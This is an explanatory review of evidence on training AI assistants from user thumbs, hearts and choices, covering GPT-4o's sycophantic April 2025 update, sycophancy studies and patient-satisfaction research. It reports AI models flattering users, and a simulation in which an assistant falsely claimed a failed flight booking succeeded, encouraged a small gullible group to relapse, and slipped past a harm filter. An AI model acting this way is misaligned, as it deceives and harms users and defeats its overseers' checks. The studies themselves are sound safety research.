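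The team also cites the failure of version 12 of its characters. On conversations from users, Meta's reward models preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, whereas successful versions had usually scored between 50% and 65%. On conversations from internal testing, they preferred it only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the number of people chatting hardly changed (+0.05%), but those people chatted 2.9% less. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

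Version 12 is weak evidence against training on thumbs in particular, because Nie and colleagues blame over-optimisation, and the main part of the reward came from raters' preferences, with user reactions only supplementing it. Meta responded by aiming for win rates of about 60% and treating anything above 65% as a warning. It still uses predictions of whether users will give a thumbs-up or keep chatting, but only to help rank candidate answers before fine-tuning on the best. Later versions gained users again.

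One of the two Meta teams trains on hearts at a low weight, while the other keeps thumbs out of reinforcement learning. Both found that users reward a warm ending, and since the teams worked on different products, the pattern probably isn't limited to one app.

### Choosing between two answers

ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers to their question and asks which is better. This avoids some of the problems with hearts and thumbs, because the same person judges both answers at the same moment and neither gains from an easy topic or a generous user. Asking for a choice also produces the pairs that reward models normally learn from.

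A user who is shown two answers and wants to get on with their work may click one without reading both. Companies can't easily catch this by planting questions with known answers or asking the same question twice, because users decide what to ask.

Cai and Li suggest getting the two answers from models of different strength. Let μ be the share of choices that the stronger model would win if everyone paid attention, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 (clicking at random) to 1 (always choosing carefully). Then

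P(the user chooses the stronger model) = ½ + η(μ − ½).

If μ, the rate at which a careful user picks the stronger model, is 80%, that user picks it about 40 times in 50. A user who clicks at random picks it about 25 times, so 50 choices are enough to tell them apart. If μ is 55%, the expected counts are 27.5 and 25, and chance would easily hide the difference. The method estimates all users' attentiveness together and drops those who seem careless.

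Cai and Li tested whether filtering out inattentive users improves training, using 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each. A reward model made the careful choices and a coin toss made the careless ones. Training on only the most attentive 80% of users, instead of all of them, raised the new assistant's win rate against the starting model by 1 to 6 percentage points across four set-ups. Filtering didn't help when users chose between two answers from the same model.

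The simulation leaves out people with unusual tastes. Someone who reads carefully and prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and the company would discard their choices. A bias that users share is a more serious problem than careless clicks. If most users like flattery, the method will classify people who choose flattering answers as attentive.

ChatGPT showed users these comparisons millions of times a day, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. OpenAI used the results to train GPT-4o, its default model from May 2024, and called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. People who worked on the model told the *Journal* that early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. But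 visitors to LMArena loved them, and the number of daily ChatGPT users rose so much that one person who worked on the model called it a "wow" bump.

That account comes from unnamed insiders, and answers that improved little in science may still have been better for drafting an email. Still, a small gain in science is what one would expect if users were choosing mainly on style. The *Journal* also reports some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

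### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what happened. Besides flattering people, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

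OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, for things such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The combined model generally did well on the usual automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. In the usual A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users, those users seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs and side-by-side choices, the same kind of feedback it had just used to train the model. A model that had learned to get a thumbs-up by flattering users would probably pass.

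Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good metrics. It launched the model based on the metrics, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

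*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. One, which staff called HH, stood out. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user.

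Three employees told the *Times* that this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the warning sounds much clearer in the *Times* version.

Many users disliked HH as soon as it was released. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The users who complained were the most vocal, and may have been no more typical than those who click a thumb. But their complaints show how a trial can miss strong dislike. A friendlier answer wins on average if most people slightly prefer it, even if a minority can't stand it.

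The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because the company did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### What caused the sycophancy

OpenAI states as fact that it added the thumbs reward, that the trial results were good, and that it released the model even though some testers had doubts. It is less certain about what caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that each of the changes may have contributed in combination. It believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

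OpenAI's earlier and shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says more bluntly that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The *Times* goes further, reporting that the teams investigating HH traced the problem to training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

These accounts agree, but OpenAI has not published a comparison of the same update trained with and without the thumbs reward, which would settle whether the reward caused the sycophancy. HH did well in the trial, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. This is good evidence that user approval failed to detect the sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the thumbs reward caused it. OpenAI also defends the signal, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

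OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. It now treats problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the trial numbers look good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also planned to let users opt in to an early phase and comment before a release. OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, but did not explain how it would measure it.

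OpenAI still had commercial reasons to use people's reactions. When it replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained about the new model's colder tone that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, the *Journal* reports, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI told the newspaper that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review.

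OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* says the official reason was declining use, but also cites *Journal* reporting that officials had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because people had to pay for access and select it themselves. OpenAI also said it took account of people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

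### Learning which users to flatter

An assistant can only learn what pleases paid raters in general, because it has no information about the particular rater who will judge its answer, but it often has a good deal of information about a user, from the conversation and sometimes from memory. Williams and colleagues tested whether training on user reactions could teach a model to treat some users worse than others.

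The researchers used language models to simulate users, because testing harmful advice on real people would have been unethical and expensive. The assistant, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that had already been trained to be safe, talked to these simulated users, which then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

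In one set-up, simulated users asked the assistant to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see what the tool had done, and they tended to react badly to news of an error. The assistant learned to say that it had booked the flight, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In another set-up, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and approved when it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to give this encouragement within a few rounds of training.

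A model can be expected to learn to encourage harm if every user rewards it, so the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users do so, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The assistant learned to encourage harm when talking to the 2% and still gave the others appropriate answers. It told the two groups apart by their background descriptions, which portrayed the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The result also held when the descriptions did not say that anyone was gullible.

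Training produces this split because treating the two groups differently earns the highest reward. The model would lose approval from the 2% if it gave everyone good advice, and from the 98% if it encouraged everyone.

Common tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem, because the model scored the same on them before and after training with 2% susceptible users. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training mix. Before each round of training, the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations that looked harmful. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of making one, which is harder to spot.

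The simulation shows what training on such reactions can do, but not how many real people react that way. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users and concede that one of their set-ups is unrealistic. The models were small and are now old, although larger ones with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. Evidence from real users supports the assumption that some people approve of harmful answers, since Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that could distort their judgement.

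Real reactions are also much rarer than simulated ones, which could make a small group either harder or easier to learn from. If susceptible users click as rarely as everyone else, the training data will contain few examples from them. But if 2% of users are susceptible and each leaves ten times as many hearts as other users, perhaps because they are more attached to the assistant, they would supply about 17% of all hearts.

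## Whether people approve of answers that harm their judgement or well-being

Researchers can't check personal advice, such as what to do after a quarrel with a sister, against a reference book as they can a drug dose. Instead, they have studied how talking to an assistant affects people's judgement, relationships and mood, and whether people approve of conversations that leave them worse off.

### How often assistants side with the user

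In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 everyday requests for advice, each paired with a human reply from Reddit or a professional advice columnist. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge quarrels, and the readers had blamed the poster in every one. The third contained 6,560 statements describing harmful behaviour, such as a plan to copy a supervisor's signature onto a document.

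The models sided with the user in 51% of the quarrels. They also affirmed 47% of the harmful statements on which they took a clear position. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. GPT-4o excused this and called the poster's intention to clean up commendable.

A table in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that AI models affirmed users in 77% to 94% of everyday requests, with an average of 87%. Humans did so in 39%, so the models affirmed users more than twice as often, a gap of 48 percentage points. The study's best-known figure is easy to misread. Cheng and colleagues write that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and The Decoder repeated the figure in that form, but a 49% increase from 39% would put the models at only 58%.

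The 49 appears to be the average of this gap and the figures for the other two sets, 51 and 47, so it is also in percentage points. But it combines figures that aren't directly comparable. The human rate for the quarrels is zero only because the researchers picked posts that readers had condemned, and they report no human rate for the harmful statements.

These rates also leave out most of the answers, because Cheng and colleagues counted only those that explicitly endorsed or criticised what the user had done. For the everyday requests, this excluded 69% of the human replies and 57% to 86% of each model's. When all answers are counted, the models explicitly endorsed the user in about 25% and humans in about 12%. The models were still about twice as likely to endorse the user, but the gap shrank to 13 percentage points.

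The human replies came from columnists and from strangers on Reddit, who can be harsh. One told a poster, "You're not just selfish. You're deluded." A friend might have sided with the poster more often. The models are also old now, as Cheng and colleagues tested them between March and August 2025. Isley and colleagues found no sign that Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash took the poster's side in similar quarrels, so the problem may have shrunk.

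### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants read one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum and imagined being the poster. In one, a man tells relatives at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife miscarried. Participants then read an AI reply that either defended or criticised the poster. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had told the model to stay polite and to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

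The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after agreement than after criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemmas, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Written dilemmas, with a "human" or "AI" label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participants' own conflicts, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

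The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they had already made up their minds. Their willingness to make amends was about 10% lower after the assistant agreed with them, which implies it was still above the middle of the scale. In the written dilemmas, people also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

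Participants nevertheless rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted them more. After the live chat, people who had talked to the agreeing model said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions, by 0.61 points on a 7-point scale.

A warmer tone did not change how much the replies influenced people's judgement of the quarrel. People rated a reply higher if they believed a person had written it, but agreement swayed them just as much when they knew the reply came from an AI. The agreeing model may have influenced people partly because it raised the other person's point of view in fewer than one in ten replies, far less often than the critical model did.

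All three experiments compared agreement with criticism, without a neutral reply, so they can't show how much of each difference came from agreement making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval, which would make a neutral comparison hard to design.

It is also unclear whether agreement made people's judgement worse in the live chat. The researchers asked for conflicts in which either side might have a point, such as leaving a sibling off the guest list for a small party. Some participants were probably in the right, and the critical model may have talked them into apologies they did not owe. The case for harm is stronger in the written dilemmas, where Reddit's readers had blamed the poster. Both models in the live chat were also instructed not to suggest any action unless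 the participant asked about it, whereas an ordinary assistant might tell someone that their anger makes sense and still suggest ringing their sister.

The study's experiments varied a model's instructions, not its training. They show how agreeable replies affect people, but other studies have to show whether training on ratings produces such replies. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a response printed in *Science*, which also published the study, therefore goes too far in crediting the experiments with establishing a causal link between how developers align their models and how users behave.

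### When the preferred advice is better

People who like AI advice may be right to like it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and compared the most popular human replies with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others who give advice in their jobs judged the replies without knowing who had written them. They ranked both models' replies above the top human reply, and the models' lead grew when the judges considered which advice would do the most good in the long run.

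This counts against the idea that people prefer AI advice only when it pleases them as the person asking, because the judges had not asked for the advice and were thinking about lasting benefit. But they were only predicting that benefit, and nobody checked whether the posters became more disciplined. The judges also scored GPT-4o above GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better. GPT-4o may have given better advice despite flattering people a little more, or the judges may have liked the flattery too.

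### Which conversations Claude's users liked

In a 2026 study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems in ordinary use. They used language models to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three ways the assistant might lead someone astray: confirming a false belief, making a moral judgement that belonged to the user, or taking over a personal decision. In some of the severe cases, Claude assured people that they really were the victims of surveillance or a conspiracy. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for people to send and told them to wait three or four hours before sending them.

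Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers took the ratings from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so programmers giving a thumbs-down when code fails can't explain it.

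A risky conversation doesn't necessarily harm anyone, so Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Some users had adopted a false belief, writing things like "you've opened my eyes", and a few had then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. These conversations also got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or accepted a moral judgement that was not theirs. Many of these users expressed regret. Some who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their intuition.

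The contrast partly results from how the researchers identified harm. They often identified regretted actions from users' complaints, and users who complain are likely to give a thumbs-down. They identified false beliefs by looking for users who had embraced them, and a user who is delighted with a discovery is likely to give a thumbs-up. A company that trained on the ratings would still see this contrast, because users can mark down an answer they regret but not a falsehood they still believe.

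Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have disliked the risky part but liked the rest. Users also did not see a more careful reply to the same message, which they might have liked even better. The higher ratings therefore show that risky answers did not stop users from rating the conversations highly, but they do not show that users preferred those answers to good advice.

The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic released new models at about that time, but users may also have changed, for instance by becoming more willing to discuss personal troubles. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes, so the rise does not establish that training on approval increased the risk.

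### Whether a reward model shares the users' taste

Anthropic does not train Claude on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of its reward models, trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, would also favour answers that harm users' judgement or well-being. They generated 3,600 conversations designed to elicit a bad reply and kept the 360 that most often produced one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring reply from samples of different sizes.

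The share of risky replies changed little when the reward model had more replies to choose from. For comparison, the researchers simulated one selector that always avoided a risky reply if it could and another that always chose one if it could. The reward model's results were far from both. It didn't show the strong preference for risky replies that the thumbs data seemed to show, but it didn't steer the assistant away from them either.

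The test has several weaknesses. The conversations were artificial, and the language model that graded the replies sometimes classed two with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Picking the best of 32 replies is also light optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 2.5 from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the effects of light optimisation are a poor guide to the effects of much heavier optimisation.

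### Following advice without feeling better

A single thumbs-up can't show whether advice helps in the following weeks. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked them two weeks afterwards, and the figure was 60% even for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations.

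Luettgau and colleagues found no significant lasting difference in well-being between people who had discussed a personal problem and people who had just had a casual conversation. The conversations may have been too short to have a lasting effect, whatever the quality of the advice, since 20 minutes with a good friend might not change someone's well-being two weeks later either. Some participants may also have already planned to do what GPT-4o suggested. But if most people act on an assistant's advice, even about serious problems, then bad advice that they like can do real damage.

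### Liking and wanting over a month

Longer use can also change how much people like an assistant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes, to control how strongly its replies encouraged friendship. Adding the vector made the model warm, humorous and ready to talk about its supposed feelings, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of five settings, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

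After the first conversation, people rated the friendly models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly models less engaging over time and the cold ones more so. They never found the friendly models more helpful. A company that collected ratings only in first conversations would have ranked the models correctly on engagement but greatly overestimated the long-run difference. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overstate how much people will approve of friendly behaviour in the long run.

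People came to like the friendly models less but grew more attached to them. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. Someone may keep checking a phone, for example, even when it no longer gives them much pleasure. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. This sadness rose in every group, and faster with friendlier models, even as people felt less understood by the model. Those who had used friendly models also ended the month with a stronger wish for AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100.

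The researchers sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking and wanting of the model rose or fell. Both rose for 45.2% of people, who seem simply to have enjoyed the experience. Another 23.0% wanted the model more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. But if both trends were pure noise, about a quarter of people would fall into each group, so a share of this size could arise by chance. The comparison between models is more informative. For every 23 people given a friendly model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the dependency pattern, though the statistical evidence was modest (P = 0.025 on a one-sided test).

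Four weeks of friendly conversation had no discernible effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. Friendly models improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones immediately after a conversation, but that benefit shrank over the month. People assigned to discuss their emotions finished with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people assigned to discuss politics. But they did no worse than a separate group who had talked to the model only once, which suggests that the emotional conversations failed to help rather than caused harm.

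People liked the +0.5 setting best and found the friendliest model off-putting, so a developer who trained for approval would have a reason to stop short of maximum friendliness. But the +0.5 setting also created the most attachment and the strongest wish for more AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like their model at about +0.3.

### Personalised advice over five days

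*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether an assistant has a stronger effect on users when it has more information about them. In the study, 992 people talked with a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's model had access to their earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's had no information about them.

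Each day, all three groups felt closer to the model and found it more competent and useful. Personalisation made no significant difference to any of these. At first it made people less willing to take the model's advice, possibly because they found it presumptuous, but this effect had weakened by the fifth day.

People who used the plain model or the one with a memory ended the week less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but those whose model had a questionnaire profile did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model working from a profile seems more like a machine and so doesn't replace a human adviser as easily. They had not predicted this pattern. Every participant talked to an AI, so the experiment did not measure the effect of thinking about relationship problems for five days without one. Akbulut and colleagues do cite a separate 2026 experiment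 by Ibrahim and colleagues in which longer exposure to AI reduced people's satisfaction with human company.

People's opinions changed in opposite directions in the two trials. In the newer one, by Google DeepMind, people found relationship advice more useful each day, while in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, they found emotional conversations less helpful as the month went on. The Google DeepMind trial set a different topic each day, which may have kept people interested, and five days may be too short for them to get bored.

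### Choosing comfort or deference

One reply to this evidence is that people are entitled to like being comforted. Someone who has already heard three friends' criticisms may want sympathy from an assistant, and the improvement in mood that Kirk and colleagues measured is a benefit even if it fades. People may also have good reasons to hand over a decision. Sharma and colleagues accept that patients can defer to doctors, and children to parents, without harm, and that thumbs-up ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer. A person who hates writing break-up messages may be right to thank Claude for a good one.

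This defence works best when people know what they are getting. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, 7% of people who talked to the agreeing model spontaneously called it objective, fair or unbiased, as did 8% of those who talked to the critical model. So at least some people thought a model instructed to take their side was impartial. In the experiment with labels, agreement also swayed people more if they saw the adviser as objective. Someone who asks for an outside opinion and gets flattery hasn't chosen to be comforted, even if they rate the answer highly.

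Another objection is that people may get over the effects of one conversation. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions minutes after the chat and did not check whether anyone apologised later. Kirk and colleagues' results give this objection some support. People who had talked to a model only once showed no effect of its friendliness a month later on their emotional and social health or their wish for AI companionship. That wish increased only among people who had talked to a friendly model every weekday.

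Regular users also give a company most of its feedback. If using a friendly assistant every day makes them want more friendliness, their later ratings will partly reflect preferences they developed by using earlier versions. The company will have trouble distinguishing those preferences from the ones they started with.

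## Whether satisfaction matches results in health, learning and work

Hospitals and universities asked people how satisfied they were long before AI assistants existed, and they also record deaths and grades. Researchers can therefore compare what people thought of a service with what happened to them afterwards. In some comparisons satisfied people did better, and in others they did no better or even worse.

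### Patient satisfaction and survival

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), a widely publicised American study, found that satisfied patients were more likely to die. It used a national survey of 51,946 adults who had recently seen a doctor. The satisfaction score combined five answers: how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with the patient, and an overall mark out of 10. The researchers then tracked hospital use and spending over the following year, and deaths among 36,428 of the patients over an average of 3.9 years.

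One study compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for age, income, insurance, smoking, health and earlier use of care. The most satisfied had 8% lower odds of an emergency visit but 12% higher odds of a hospital stay. Their care cost 8.8% more, and their death rate was 26% higher (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%). Since 3.8% of all patients died, that is roughly one extra death per 100 people.

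Fenton and colleagues suggest that patients often ask for tests and drugs that do them little good, that doctors please them by agreeing, and that unnecessary treatment sometimes does harm. This would be a human version of sycophancy, but the study did not measure whether any treatment was unnecessary. Another possible explanation is that seriously ill people depend more on their doctors and are more grateful to them. Fenton and colleagues found evidence against this. The most satisfied patients reported better health, and the difference in death rates grew to 44% when the researchers left out patients with poor health and several chronic diseases. However, a survey can easily miss how ill someone is.

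*Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* reanalyzes the same data, separating deaths that medical care can prevent from those it can't, such as deaths from advanced pancreatic cancer. Satisfaction was significantly linked to the unpreventable deaths but not to the preventable ones. Of the five questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly linked to mortality. Doctors may well spend more time with people who are dying, so this pattern fits the gratitude explanation better than the unnecessary-treatment explanation. However, only about a fifth of the deaths were preventable, so the reanalysis could have missed a real effect among them. More than half of the patients also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, which makes it less likely that one year's score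 reveals much about their care over the next five.

The evidence that satisfying patients raises their risk of death is therefore weak, but the link between satisfaction and spending looks firmer. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* used later data from the same national survey, covering 10,157 adults, and again found that people whose care cost more were more satisfied. Healthier people were also more satisfied.

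### Hospitals that patients like

Satisfaction scores are much better at comparing hospitals. A simple comparison can mislead, because the sickest patients may seek out the best hospitals. *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*, by Doyle, Graves and Gruber, avoids this problem by studying patients who arrive by ambulance. American ambulance companies tend to favour particular hospitals, and chance largely determines which company answers an emergency call. Two neighbours with the same illness can therefore end up in different hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health.

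The study covered 546,700 emergencies among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. It measured satisfaction using official surveys that asked earlier patients about their care, including cleanliness, pain relief and how well staff communicated. When a hospital scored 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, the share of patients who died within a year was 2.8 percentage points lower (the average was 37.2%), and the share who had to return to hospital within 30 days was 2.1 points lower (the average was 15.0%). Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly.

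These estimates are imprecise, and the true difference in deaths over a year could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 5 points. When Doyle and colleagues added other quality measures to the analysis, such as how reliably a hospital gives recommended treatments, the difference shrank to 2.1 points and was no longer quite statistically significant. Satisfaction may therefore add some information beyond those measures, but the evidence is borderline.

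Hospital scores work better than individual ones partly because averaging removes most of the differences between patients. Suppose only 2% of the variation in patients' scores comes from the hospital, and the rest comes from temperament, illness and luck. By the formula for combining several psychiatrists' ratings, the average of 300 patients would still have a reliability of 0.86. A dying patient's gratitude also can't distort the result in this study, because the scores came from other people. Similarly, a single thumbs-up is weak evidence about a single answer, but the average rating from thousands of users may be a fair guide to which of two assistants is better, though averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the users share.

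The study also does not show that a hospital would save lives by raising its scores. A well-run hospital probably has both attentive nurses and fewer deaths. If a hospital raised its scores by improving the food, there is no reason to expect fewer deaths.

Other hospital studies also link satisfaction with better results. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites Tsai and colleagues, who found that major surgery cost Medicare $2,698 less over 30 days at hospitals with higher satisfaction. The savings came mostly from care after discharge and from fewer return visits. Fenton and colleagues found the opposite relationship between satisfaction and spending. *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites a study by Boulding and colleagues that linked patients' satisfaction with their hospital care and discharge planning to fewer readmissions.

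The research on safety is less consistent. *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies, nearly all of which compared patients' experiences against either harmful events or a hospital's safety culture. Seven found a consistent positive link, six found none, and 17 had mixed results. No study found that patients had better experiences where care was less safe, so good experiences and safety seem rarely to conflict outright.

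All six studies that found no link used only overall satisfaction, while two of the seven consistent ones asked about communication and information. Specific questions may therefore be more useful than a general one, although the other five consistent studies also used overall satisfaction. King and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low, and none of the studies was a randomised trial. In several, the measure of safety was itself an opinion, such as the grade nurses gave their own hospital.

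### Using a chatbot to decide about symptoms

An assistant can be medically knowledgeable and well liked without helping people make better decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of a medical problem, such as a student's sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. Participants chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

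The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time when the researchers gave them the cases directly. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right action about as often as people without a chatbot, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

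Some people left out symptoms when they described their case, and some missed the relevant conditions that the models suggested. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but they typically mentioned wrong ones as well. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those that people then wrote down, so people were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o, though only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

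Bean and colleagues also asked participants whether they would recommend chatbots to family and friends for medical purposes. People who had used GPT-4o were more willing to do so than people who had not used a chatbot, although they were no better at choosing the right action and worse at naming conditions. Users of the other two models got similar results but were no more willing to recommend chatbots than the group without one. GPT-4o users must have been responding to something other than better decisions, perhaps the way it wrote. Nobody had told the participants whether their decisions were right, so they had little else by which to judge the chatbot.

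People were more confident when they had chosen the right action, so a company might learn more by asking users how sure they are about what to do next than by asking whether they would recommend the product. The study did not compare the two questions directly.

The participants were imagining an illness, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, as doctors do.

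A newer system that does ask such questions had better results. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AMIE, a medical assistant from Google that interviewed 100 patients by text before their urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. Patients reported high satisfaction. When researchers checked the patients' records eight weeks later, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Independent clinicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinic's, but found the clinic's plans more practical and cost-effective.

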